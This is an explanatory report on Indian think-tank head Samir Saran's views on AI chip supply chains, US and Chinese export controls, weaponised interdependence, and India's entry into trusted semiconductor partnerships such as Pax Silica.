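# Samir Saran on Semiconductors, Computing Power and Technological Dependence as a Weapon

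## Who is Samir Saran, and how can technological dependence be used as a weapon?

Samir Saran is the president of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi, and a frequent commentator on India's foreign policy and the politics of technology. One of his subjects is who controls the chips and computing power behind artificial intelligence, and what that control means for countries that have to buy both from abroad. He trained as an electrical engineer and later took a master's degree in media studies at the London School of Economics. According to his profile at the World Economic Forum, he curates the Raisina Dialogue, India's annual conference on geopolitics, founded CyFy, a yearly conference on cybersecurity and internet governance, and sits on the board of Digital Peace Now, Microsoft's campaign against cyberwarfare by governments. (Shyam Saran, a former Indian foreign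 secretary who also writes on AI, is a different person.)

Before joining ORF, Saran worked in telecoms, fibre and several other businesses at the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries, according to a speakers' bureau page, Engage4more's *Samir Saran*. Reliance is also ORF's largest donor. It gave 225 million of the roughly 370 million rupees in domestic contributions that ORF declared for April 2024 to March 2025. ORF separately declared about 185 million rupees in foreign contributions for the same period, so Reliance supplied roughly two-fifths of the total. Recent foreign donors include the Gates Foundation, the US State Department, the British Foreign Office, Google, Microsoft and the American chip designer Qualcomm. India's foreign ministry also pays for projects, and Huawei gave a million rupees in late 2016. Several of these companies sell chips, cloud computing or telecoms and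 have a financial stake in who may buy what from whom, though none of this proves that a donor shaped anything Saran wrote.

Saran co-wrote *Pax Sinica* (2019), about China's rise and its implications for India, with Akhil Deo. *The New World Disorder and the Indian Imperative* (2020), written with the politician and writer Shashi Tharoor, is about the weakening of the international order. *GeoTechnoGraphy* (2025), written with Anirban Sarma, is the closest to this report's subject. Its title is Saran and Sarma's term for how geography, technology and society now shape power together. Saran discusses chips in op-eds, passages of the books and panel remarks, often briefly. He assumes some knowledge of how the chip industry works and of what governments have done with it since 2022.

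### How an advanced chip is made

Nvidia's H200 is the example here because the US and Chinese governments have been bargaining over it since late 2025. It is a GPU (graphics processing unit), the kind of chip used to train and run most AI models.

Nvidia's engineers, mostly in California, design the circuits, but the company owns no chip factory. Its main rivals in design, such as AMD, are also American, though Huawei designs AI chips in China. Nobody can place 80 billion transistors by hand, so designers rely on software that turns a description of what the chip should do into a physical layout and tests it before manufacturing. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, lead the market for this software, and the third large supplier, a unit of Germany's Siemens, is based in Oregon.

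The factory then needs machines to lay down thin films of material, print patterns on them with light and etch those patterns into the films, layer upon layer. American, Japanese and Dutch companies make the best of these machines. One Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. Chipmakers use ASML's equipment to make roughly 90% of all semiconductors, according to *Tech War 2.0* (Teer, 2025), a brief for the European Union's security studies institute.

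Fabrication happens in Taiwan at TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Only Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States still try to match it at the most advanced level. The last step is packaging, in which the finished processor goes onto a base beside stacks of very fast memory supplied by SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC also does much of this advanced packaging in Taiwan. Simpler packaging is spread more widely, with a good deal of it in China and Malaysia.

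The United States dominates chip design and design software, shares the equipment stage with the Netherlands and Japan, and relies heavily on Taiwan for the rest. No country could make an H200 by itself. Each of these stages is a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that others cannot easily bypass it.

China's strength lies in materials. Teer, using American and British geological data, puts its recent share of world primary production at 98% for gallium and 94% for germanium, two metals used in some specialised chips and optical parts. For the mining of rare earths, the metals used in high-performance magnets, the figure is 71%. *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a Global Rift newsletter, puts China's share of rare-earth refining above 90%. Much of this business makes little profit, which is partly why other countries let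 it go.

### Weaponised interdependence

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, political scientists in Washington, call turning such positions into pressure "weaponised interdependence". *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) begins with a puzzle about why foreign companies had to care about US sanctions on Iran. When Donald Trump reimposed the sanctions in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign companies that might have no presence in the United States.

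Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, the best-known theorists of the older liberal school, held that economic ties make countries depend on each other, and that lopsided networks tend to even out as new hubs appear. Farrell and Newman think the reverse happens. They describe the world economy as a network of nodes (banks, exchanges, firms) and the ties between them. A newcomer gains most by linking to a node that already has many links, because that is where the customers, low costs and know-how are. The big nodes therefore get bigger, until the network has a hub-and-spoke shape and it is hard for anyone to leave a hub unless others leave too.

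Their main case is SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging service through which banks send each other payment instructions. A group of European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system that the future Citibank was building. Some 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 it had about 11,000 member institutions in more than 200 countries. Nobody had planned it as an instrument of state power, but it had created a much larger dependence than the one its founders wanted to avoid.

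A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect" after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can see every inmate. It can also shut other states out of the hub or penalise them for using it, which Farrell and Newman call the "chokepoint effect". They distinguish both effects from the advantage of having a large market, and from the case where one country buys something it needs from another and has no substitute for it.

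Few states can use hubs to monitor other countries or cut them off. The state needs physical or legal control over the hub or the company that runs it, and hubs cluster in rich countries, above all the United States. Farrell and Newman name the European Union and, increasingly, China as the other main candidates. The state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub, and domestic norms that permit this. Farrell and Newman use the internet to show why legal authority matters. The US government could oblige American internet companies to hand over information, but it had no legal machinery for ordering them to cut another country off. If several countries share control of the hubs, they have to act together. In bank messaging, the United States and its allies could both monitor other countries and cut them off, as long as they agreed.

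The paper tests its argument on banking and the internet, and covers supply chains in little more than a footnote citing a press report on Huawei. The argument still fits chipmaking well, because a handful of firms control each stage and TSMC's lead rests on the learning-by-doing that the theory describes. It fits raw materials less well. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that many suppliers sell, and a mine or refinery is not a hub in the way SWIFT is. China's hold on gallium is closer to the older idea of a buyer with no other seller, though the difference may not matter much to the buyer.

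### Chips against minerals, 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the Biden administration introduced export controls, government rules that forbid sales abroad or require a license for them, on advanced chips and chipmaking technology for China. Its national security adviser had said a few weeks earlier that the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible" in the most basic technologies. By the end of Biden's term, Teer writes, the controls covered AI chips such as Nvidia's A100, advanced memory, manufacturing equipment and design software, or nearly every stage described above.

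As the theory explains, the Americans could not do this alone. ASML needs a Dutch export licence to sell EUV machines to China, and the Dutch government had withheld one since 2019. In 2023 the Netherlands, together with the United States and Japan, added controls on some older lithography machines. These controls can extend to servicing and spare parts, so the allies could in principle stop machines already running in Chinese factories, at least until Chinese engineers learned to maintain them themselves.

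Meanwhile, China had been building its own licensing system. It put controls on gallium and germanium in August 2023, and in 2024 generally banned their export to the United States. In April 2025, with Trump back in office and raising tariffs, it began requiring case-by-case licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets for electric cars and missiles. On 9 October 2025 it announced far wider controls, which for the first time covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The US government had long claimed the same authority over foreign-made chips. Exporters seeking a licence have to tell officials who the buyer is and often what the goods are for, so both governments gained something of the panopticon effect along with the chokepoint.

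The terms between the two sides then changed quickly. Trump's second administration had blocked even the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with earlier export rules. Later in 2025 it allowed H20 sales again, on condition that Nvidia pay the government 15% of the revenue. It also postponed a rule extending its trade blacklists to the subsidiaries of companies already on them. In December Trump offered to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

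Teer argues that mineral shortages in American defence and civilian factories led the administration to give up controls that its predecessors had called non-negotiable. The timing supports him, and so does the breadth of the damage. China cut exports to almost every country, whereas the American controls had left China free to buy the simpler chips that most of its industry uses. But Teer adds that Trump personally had little interest in technological containment. And AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) traces the H200 decision to a summit with Xi Jinping and to months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. A president who already wanted the sales would have needed less pressure to allow them. The minerals probably explain the timing of the retreat better than its full extent. Whether the chip controls had been working until then is a separate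 dispute.

### The rules in late 2026

In January 2026 the US government began reviewing applications to export H200 chips to China case by case, subject to security conditions. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff, and then on to China. The government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Since then, most of the obstruction has come from China. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that deliveries were still negligible in July despite a growing number of licensed buyers. The first chips for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August under Chinese import licences. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, most of each company's American allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside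 the mainland. By November some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, had not let them in. On 17 November Nvidia's then interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping any. Kress did not say why shipments had stopped. Farrell and Newman's chokepoint works on countries that cannot bear to lose the hub, but the Chinese government was turning away chips that its own companies wanted.

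China's mineral controls are partly in force and partly on hold. China still requires the export licences it introduced in April 2025 for seven rare earths. It suspended the broader October 2025 package for a year after Trump and Xi met, and on 9 November 2026 extended the pause to 10 January 2027 while trade talks continued, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). The ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is on hold until 27 January, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, but sales to American military users remain forbidden. Because the pauses are so short, China can keep threatening to restore the controls while giving up almost nothing.

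The United States tightened its controls again in the same month. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), announced a rule against remote access, which means renting time on advanced chips in a third country instead of importing them. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For certain kinds of access, the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American regulators' measure of chip speed, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Based on Nvidia's published speeds, that is about 760 H200 chips, a small data centre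 by current standards. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, the day after the rule was filed.

The rule also affects countries outside the dispute. It adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but not India, on the grounds that the chips might be passed on to China. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian-owned data centre therefore needs a US licence for hardware that an American competitor in Malaysia can buy without one.

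## How does Saran think control of technology becomes power over other countries?

Saran wrote about technological power with three different co-authors between 2019 and 2025. At first he worried about the Chinese government, but by 2025 he worried mostly about a handful of American companies. He hardly mentions chips, so readers have to infer his view of them from what he wrote about apps, telecoms equipment and AI.

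### China's grip, 2019 and 2020

In *Pax Sinica*, Saran and Deo argue that Chinese foreign policy under Xi Jinping has aimed at "remaking the international order in its image". Kewalramani (2020) quotes this phrase as their thesis in *Shifting Strands in the Global Balance of Power*. China pursues this aim mostly through loans and construction. Through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of ports, railways and pipelines abroad, it offers money and technology to governments that are short of both, and gains power over the borrowers.

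Ganesan (2021), in a review also titled *Pax Sinica*, retells the book's example of the Maldives. China had no embassy there until 2012. By 2018, it was responsible for an $800 million airport and a $400 million bridge, and a disputed trade agreement had leased islands to China for fifty years. India was losing influence. Ganesan adds that China builds supply chains that companies and countries can leave only at great cost. This is close to a chokepoint, though the wording may be Ganesan's rather than the book's.

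Reviewers said less about technology. Singh's *India's China destiny* mentions China's use of technological progress to gain influence and its ambition to become a "cybersuperpower". Saran and Deo wanted India to respond by taking a larger part in global governance and building inclusive international platforms. In ORF's *The interplay between China, the United States, and India* (2019), Rakesh Sood, a former ambassador and ORF fellow, doubted that such ideas would matter much without economic and military strength. Singh thought the book accepted New Delhi's claims about India's new importance uncritically, even though its own comparisons showed India far behind China.

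Saran's tone hardened in the summer of 2020, after 20 Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops in the Galwan valley. India's government banned 59 apps on 29 June. In *Resisting Chinese encroachment*, an op-ed to which Deo contributed, Saran (2020) urged it to go much further. He uses Farrell and Newman's idea almost by name, writing that China's ambitions require it to "create lock-ins through standards and infrastructure" and to weaponise economic and technological interdependence.

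Saran describes several ways Chinese control of technology could hurt India. A Chinese-owned app can gather data on Indians and alter what they read. During a border stand-off at Doklam in 2017, he says, Indian security officials discovered that the Chinese-owned UC Browser was filtering certain news on Android phones in India. Each new user also makes a platform more valuable and supplies data for its research, so Indians who use Chinese apps help develop technology that China may turn against them. Beijing can also retaliate easily because India buys so many of its electronics, pharmaceuticals and industrial inputs from China. Saran accepts that platforms from other countries interfere with content too, but he thinks China's security laws and a ruling party hostile to India make the Chinese ones intolerable.

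Saran's remedy was for India to bar Huawei from its 5G networks, rebuild its supply chains and work with friendly countries, since "political trust is increasingly going to shape the direction of technology flows". India had no chokepoint of its own to close through export controls, but it could withhold access to its very large market, which Farrell and Newman count as a separate kind of power.

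Saran was right that dependence on Chinese inputs would become a problem. CFR's *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order* cites China's rare-earth restrictions and Trump's tariffs as two examples of how weaponised interdependence has affected India. But Saran's op-ed presents the United States only as a fellow victim of Chinese interference and a possible ally.

### From governments to companies, 2023 and 2025

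Saran and Manuel Muñiz, the provost of IE University in Spain, wrote *AI, democracy and the global order* (2023) for an international audience just after the G7 summit in Hiroshima. They predict that AI will "inevitably" concentrate the gains from economic growth in some regions, industries and firms and deprive others of similar opportunities. They do not say which regions, or why. The cost of chips and data centres is an obvious reason, but they do not mention either.

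In this article, Muñiz and Saran mention China only in a ranking of the world's largest economies. They now fear "technological leviathans", states and corporations that combine mass surveillance with AI to shape and repress people's behavior, at home or across borders. Most of their remedies are international agreements, including a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons and a global charter of digital rights.

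*GeoTechnoGraphy* shifts the focus to technology companies. In *2 experts on the 'design flaws' in today's era*, an extract published in April 2025, Saran and Sarma accuse large technology firms of secretly tracking users, trying to quash rivals, releasing products before they are safe and making people dependent on their services. They call this "capitalism on steroids". They say they are not against business or markets, and they want light regulation rather than "big gov".

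Saran and Sarma trace the problem to four "design flaws". One is that technology carries the values of the place where it is made. American social networks developed under the First Amendment and then applied its idea of free speech in countries that set different limits on speech. Another is that private firms now stand between citizens and their governments, because these firms run the cloud services, online shops and networks that public life depends on.

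The other two flaws concern who makes the rules. The United States invents most of the technology and Europe writes most of the regulations, so the principles treated as universal come from a small part of the rich world. Saran and Sarma count 61 significant AI models from American institutions in 2023, against 21 from the European Union and 15 from China. These figures predate DeepSeek's success and understate China's current strength. Poorer countries often lack the institutions to handle the technology they import. In 2021, Nigeria suspended Twitter for seven months after the platform deleted a tweet by the president, citing its limited ability to regulate social media as one reason.

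In the extract's clearest case of coercion, WhatsApp and its owner, Meta, threatened in 2024 to withdraw the service from India if the government kept requiring companies to break end-to-end encryption for the police. No foreign government ordered them to do so. Saran and Sarma take the threat as proof that private firms undermine governments and citizens. The example is awkward for Saran because the Indian government wanted access to private messages, and two years earlier he had warned against all-knowing states.

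It is hard to tell how much Saran changed his mind, because he had different subjects and different co-authors. An author writing about China will mostly blame China, and one writing about digital societies will mostly blame the companies that run their platforms. The mechanism is much the same in 2025 as in 2020. More users bring more data, which makes a service better and harder to leave.

The US government, however, hardly appears as a holder of power. In the extract, the United States is the place where the inventors live, although Washington had by then been restricting chip sales for two and a half years. None of the eight chapter titles that Bhattacharji Rose lists in *GeoTechnography* refers to chips or export controls, and neither does Doszpodné Polgár's (2026) chapter-by-chapter summary in *Navigating the Nexus*.

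Reviewers mostly liked the book. *Power and Territory in the Digital Age*, published in the journal of the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, praises its up-to-date cases and how easily it tells a complicated story. Doszpodné Polgár also admires the examples but would have liked more about good practice, noting that Saran and Sarma dwell on the harms of digital life. Qadri, in *An ‘Unputdownable’ Guide to Digital Power*, objects to their reliance on Samuel Huntington, the political scientist who predicted a clash of civilisations. The review on the Indian site Brhat is entirely positive and presents the book as support for technology policy rooted in Indian philosophical traditions. Mukesh Ambani, who chairs ORF's largest donor, Reliance, endorsed the book, calling it "as timely as it is thought-provoking".

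The most useful criticism for chips comes from CEBRI's reviewer, who wanted more emphasis on how the large technology firms owe their strength to past state choices, including funding them and creating the conditions for their success. States can also use that strength. A theory in which companies are the main holders of power does not explain well why Nvidia, which has lobbied hard to sell to China, still needs Washington's permission.

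### What Saran supports on export controls

Saran comes closest to a position on export controls in two sentences of his article with Muñiz. They write that new trade regulations are "imperative" because "unfettered exports of certain technologies" can give governments powerful tools to suppress dissent and greatly increase their military strength.

So Saran supports some restrictions on selling certain technologies abroad, to limit repression and military build-up. He and Muñiz name no technology, exporter or target. They wrote seven months after the Biden administration introduced its first broad chip controls, but they do not mention those controls or repeat the administration's wider aim of keeping the largest possible lead. Their words would apply equally well to Chinese surveillance equipment. Saran's ORF colleagues Patil and Gupta report in *The Digital Silk Road and Smart City Networks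 in the Indo-Pacific* that Chinese companies have exported smart-city systems to 106 countries.

Saran does not say what should happen when controls hit a friendly country. The question is pressing for India because, under his own principle of political trust, the seller decides whom to trust. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped India's chip imports for 2025 to 2027 at the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, the H200's predecessor, according to *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, an April 2026 paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025 and had not settled on a replacement when the paper appeared. Cromer (2026), in *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability*, argues that India is now hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because Washington has moved away from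 a rules-based system.

Saran does not seem to have filled this gap since, and no remark of his own on chip controls from 2025 or 2026 has come to light. Chip supply chains and a "technopolar" world were themes of the March 2026 Raisina Dialogue, according to New Kerala's *India hosts global leaders as Raisina Dialogue 2026 focuses on AI, security* (2026). Saran curates the conference, but its programme is weak evidence of his own opinions. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, who wrote *Raisina Chronicles* with Saran, has been blunter, judging by the headline of Firstpost's *Stay on the right side of weaponisation so you don’t get hit* (2025).

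### Do export controls work?

The longest test so far is CoCom, the committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study in the Texas National Security Review, describes how it weakened. Because most advanced technology has some military use, the list of banned goods grew and became harder to enforce. The Soviets evaded the controls by smuggling, spying and buying through third countries. In 1987 American analysts found surprisingly quiet propellers on Soviet submarines, and investigators discovered that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machines. Washington's attempts to impose its own controls on its allies caused political crises within the alliances.

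CoCom probably still slowed the Soviet Union somewhat. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls and so was not a neutral judge, estimated in 1978 that the restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Philip Hanson also concludes in his history of Soviet technology imports that the embargo probably held back Soviet military development. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes more of the Soviet lag to an economy that could not make good use of the technology it obtained. Chinese firms are much better at using such technology, so a smuggled machine or chip is more useful to China than it was to the Soviet Union.

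The Takshashila Institution's paper finds that the current controls have had similarly mixed results. Without EUV machines, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, is stuck at the 7-nanometre generation while TSMC has moved to 3 nanometres and beyond. The paper estimates that the controls have gained the United States perhaps two to three years. But Chinese firms have made up for weaker chips with plentiful energy, more efficient models and a large engineering workforce, and DeepSeek and Kimi have become serious competitors. The paper also argues that the controls lead Chinese companies that cannot rely on Nvidia to put more effort into substitutes. As the substitutes improve, Nvidia loses revenue that would have paid for research, and Chinese buyers have less reason to come back.

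This argument is persuasive about chipmaking but less so about AI. Chinese companies could legally buy the H20 for much of the period, so their success does not prove that they would have succeeded without American chips. The paper acknowledges that a shortage of computing power probably constrains some of them.

They have also had illegal supplies. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026), said that the four South-East Asian countries covered by November's American rule had served as transshipment routes. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Because his company designs the chips, his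 statement makes the smuggling hard to deny, though it does not show how much takes place.

Edward Fishman, a former US sanctions official, makes the best case for export controls in a Carnegie Endowment discussion. He says Huawei's chip subsidiary has only about 1% of the market for advanced AI chips, so it is at least premature to claim that controls have simply led China to build its own. He blames their disappointing results on tightening the controls gradually, because an adversary adapts to each small increase in pressure. He also argues that a delay may be enough if the next few years decide the AI race. The 1% figure measures sales in a world market that Nvidia dominates, not what Huawei can make, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. His argument about delay is stronger, and even sceptics such as Wessner accept part of it. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology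 Competition*, Wessner (2026) thinks that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead without sustained investment at home.

The faster, tougher controls that Fishman proposes would need the allies' help, and the allies would bear much of the cost. The Economist's *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) predicts that America's MATCH Act will harm companies such as ASML and achieve little.

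The evidence supports Saran's military reason for controls better than his concern about repression. A two- or three-year delay could matter a good deal to an army, but a government that wants to watch its own citizens probably does not need the newest chips, and it can buy a working system from China.

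## Why does Saran want India in trusted chip supply chains, and has it happened?

India cannot make advanced chips, but it can try to choose its suppliers and give them reasons to need India in return. Saran (2023) made this case in *India and the U.S. can together make tech more accessible to all*, in June 2023, the week Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited Joe Biden in Washington. Foreign Policy first published the article, and ORF reprinted it under his name alone. Saran urged the two leaders to form a "strategic technology partnership". In effect, he was asking for a trusted supply chain, meaning one limited to firms and countries that the participants judge politically reliable.

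The two governments had already started in 2022, when they announced the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), a programme to connect their officials, companies and universities in fields such as chips and AI. Saran thought it was going well and wanted them to "aim even higher".

### The argument of 2023

Saran begins with the American and Indian workforces, which already overlap. The United States leads in science and engineering PhDs and India in bachelor's degrees, and in 2021 Indians received 74% of H-1B visas, the American permits for skilled foreign workers. That year the number of Indian start-ups worth more than $1 billion rose from 40 to 108, and India's "deep tech" companies, which need years and a lot of capital to reach the market, raised about $2.65 billion. He wanted Washington to start by clearing its visa backlog for Indians. His figures show plenty of skill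 and enterprise but little about chips, and an advanced chip factory costs several times what all those deep tech companies raised.

Saran calls a manufacturing supply chain with India as its hub "increasingly plausible". He cites American companies' growing interest in producing there and a memorandum on semiconductor supply chains that the US and Indian governments signed in March 2023. He does not say which stage of chipmaking India should take on.

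Saran says more about telecoms, where India was testing Open-RAN (open radio access networks), which lets operators build mobile networks from different companies' parts made to common specifications. A traditional network ties the operator to one supplier, and Huawei had become a leading one. Open-RAN would reduce that dependence, although the equipment still needs processors, many of them American designs.

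Saran also wants India and the United States to work together in the bodies that set technical standards. Shared standards would cut costs for their companies and help them against competitors from authoritarian states. In 2020 he accused China of using standards to lock customers in. He does not discuss the risk that standards favouring Indian and American companies could do the same to other countries.

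Finally, Saran wants networks to rely on secure suppliers "headquartered in states that operate under the rule of law". This is the closest he comes to defining trust, and it is more practical than the "political trust" of his 2020 op-ed because a buyer can look up where a company is based. But it doesn't account for what the company's home government might do to a foreign customer. Eight months earlier, the Biden administration had used ordinary American law to impose its chip controls on China, and Farrell and Newman count such laws among the conditions for weaponised interdependence. The rule of law may give an Indian buyer some warning, and perhaps a court to appeal to, but it also makes American export controls enforceable.

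### The partnership since 2023

The first results came in June 2023, when Indian and American officials opened a Strategic Trade Dialogue on high technology, according to CSIS's *The Strategic Convergence of the U.S.-India Innovation Partnership*. The American memory maker Micron signed an agreement that month for a plant at Sanand, in Gujarat. Micron broke ground in September 2023 and began commercial production in February 2026, according to PMINDIA, the prime minister's official website. This was the sort of investment Saran had in mind, but subsidies may explain it as well as trust does. Since 2022 the Indian government has offered to pay half the cost of such plants, according to the India Semiconductor Mission, the agency that runs the programme.

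In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries by how far the US trusted them with advanced chips. Eighteen close allies could buy freely. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026) recounts that India was in the second tier, where access depended on licences. The national cap described earlier would also have applied to that tier. Japan and Australia, India's partners in the Quad security grouping, were in the top tier, but India was not, despite two years of iCET.

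In February 2025, Trump and Modi replaced iCET with TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology), which covers AI, chips, quantum computing, biotechnology and critical minerals. *Shaping U.S.-India AI Cooperation* (Kuehn and Nandi, 2025) collects essays from a fellowship that ORF ran with its American affiliate. In one, Elie Alhajjar writes that under TRUST the governments promised to reduce regulatory barriers, align their export controls and plan more data centres and advanced processors for India.

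For the moment, the diffusion rule restricted India's access to those processors. In April 2025, experts from both countries discussed TRUST behind closed doors at Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit in New Delhi. They complained that the rule was constraining India's AI infrastructure and asked for changes to the caps, according to Carnegie India's *GTS Report 2025* (2025).

Saran spoke at the same summit, on a public panel about technology partnerships. The Tribune's *There's no way India can be out of picture when AI being discussed* (2025) quotes him as saying that "Biden was lazy in his implementation" and "Trump is going to be extractive in the implementation." He meant this largely as praise for Trump, who would "demand performance from India" and might supply it with important military platforms. He thought "a little bit of continuity and a little bit of transactionalism" could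 be the right mix for India. None of the quoted remarks is about chips or the diffusion rule.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply. In June, Arun K. Singh (2025) wrote in *TRUST and Tariffs* that the US-India relationship was being buffeted by "TRUST, Tariffs, and Trump". In August, the administration raised the tariff on most Indian goods to 50%, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil.

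Saran wrote the foreword to Kuehn and Nandi's collection, which came out in September, a month after the tariff took effect. He calls deepening the "trusted partnership" on AI "imperative", lists semiconductors and data centres among the things that now shape power, and says cooperation is "in good hands". He does not mention tariffs, but this proves little, because a foreword to a fellowship's essays is an odd place to attack one of the two governments involved. The same month, Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, a barrier to the movement of skilled workers, which was the starting point of Saran's 2023 argument.

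In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the supply chain from minerals to chips and AI. India neither signed nor took part. The American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said in January that India would be invited, and it signed on 20 February 2026, the last day of the AI summit it was hosting. By then the two governments had reached an interim trade deal. The Takshashila Institution's *India Formally Joins the Pax Silica* refers to an earlier prediction that India would join once such a deal was signed. If trade was the obstacle, India's entry depended on settling a dispute that had little to do with whether its companies were secure or its courts independent. No statement by Saran on Pax Silica has surfaced.

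Bhandari observes that the declaration is mostly about AI, which it mentions seven times, while it mentions semiconductors only once. Its purpose is to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology, and so far it has no licensing requirement. For India, this reverses the diffusion rule, at least on paper. But Bhandari thinks the details are missing, and the Takshashila Institution calls the accompanying fact sheet "heavy on announcements and light on executable policy".

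### What India's chip plants make

By August 2026 the Indian government had approved 12 semiconductor projects in six states, with investment commitments of more than 1.64 trillion rupees. Three of them were in commercial production, according to PIB's *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026), a briefing from the government's press office. Two more, at Mohali in Punjab and Surat in Gujarat, started in September, according to Open Magazine's *SEMICON India 2026* (2026).

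Most of the work is packaging and testing. Micron does this for memory chips. Kaynes, which started operations in March, makes power modules for electric vehicles and industrial systems, according to Outlook Business' *PM Modi Inaugurates India's Second Semiconductor Plant, Kaynes Semicon Begins Operations*. CG Semi, an Indian company with Japanese and Thai partners, opened its plant in July. The plant can package 200 million units a year, and the company hopes to reach 5 billion, according to PMINDIA's *PM inaugurates the CG Semi Outsourced Semiconductor Assembly and Test (OSAT) facility*. Factories worldwide ship roughly a trillion semiconductors a year, so 5 billion would be about half a percent of the total.

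These packaging plants have no process size of their own, because a figure such as 7 nanometres describes the generation of circuits on a silicon wafer, and other manufacturers make the wafers. The Tata group is building India's first large wafer factory at Dholera in Gujarat. The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expects its first wafer in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026).

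Tata had promised 28-nanometre chips, but Hsiao (2026) reports in *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm* that production will begin with 90-nanometre technology, which leading manufacturers adopted in about 2004. Such chips are still useful in cars and power equipment, but nobody could build a competitive AI processor with them. China's SMIC, by comparison, makes 7-nanometre chips.

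India is further along in design. By April 2026, 75 institutions had sent 211 chip designs for manufacture, according to PIB. It also reports seven successfully fabricated chips, including some at 12 nanometres. No Indian factory works at that size, so foreign factories must have made the 12-nanometre chips.

The next phase of the government's programme, Semicon 2.0, has a budget of 1.275 trillion rupees, up from 760 billion for the first. Much of the new emphasis is on machines and materials, where India is weak. *India's semiconductor sector needs a robust ancillary ecosystem* (Sudevan, 2026) reports that the country still imports its chip-grade materials, specialty gases, equipment and spare parts. Applied Materials, a big American equipment maker, has announced a $5 billion plan for India over ten years, including a research park and a tenfold expansion of its supply-chain capacity there,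 but it has not yet spent that money, according to Open Magazine.

Saran's idea of India as a chip hub was reasonable for assembly, since India had five plants running three years later. But the plants do little to reduce India's dependence on others for AI chips, and that will not change much when the Dholera plant opens.

### Dependence and bargaining power

One objection to membership is that it could tie India more closely to Washington. Bhandari welcomes Pax Silica but expects India to keep hedging against "any crippling dependence" on the United States. Even the cheap computing power the Indian government offers researchers and start-ups comes from Nvidia and Google chips. Bhandari wants Washington to promise not to arbitrarily withdraw technology that India has adopted.

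But India depended on American chips before it signed, and staying out in December 2025 had not made it more independent. The Takshashila Institution argues that members at least have a say in the rules. Since 2023, India has also signed chip supply chain agreements with Japan, the European Union and Singapore. These partners offer limited protection against American pressure, because Japan and the Netherlands have already joined Washington's controls on chipmaking machines.

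India would lose more by joining if it had to give up Chinese equipment. Bhandari says Indian firms may prefer low-cost Chinese hardware to the domestic suppliers their government favours. He expects India to make its own decision about Chinese suppliers, as it did with Huawei, whatever the Americans want. If he is right, India loses little by joining. But if the Americans later require members to exclude Chinese suppliers, Indian companies will pay more for servers and have fewer alternative suppliers in a dispute.

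Another objection is that India has nothing to threaten in return. Factories in China, Malaysia and elsewhere can also do the work of its packaging plants, and its mines and refineries give it nothing like China's hold on rare earths. India will not have much say in the rules if its partners can easily replace it.

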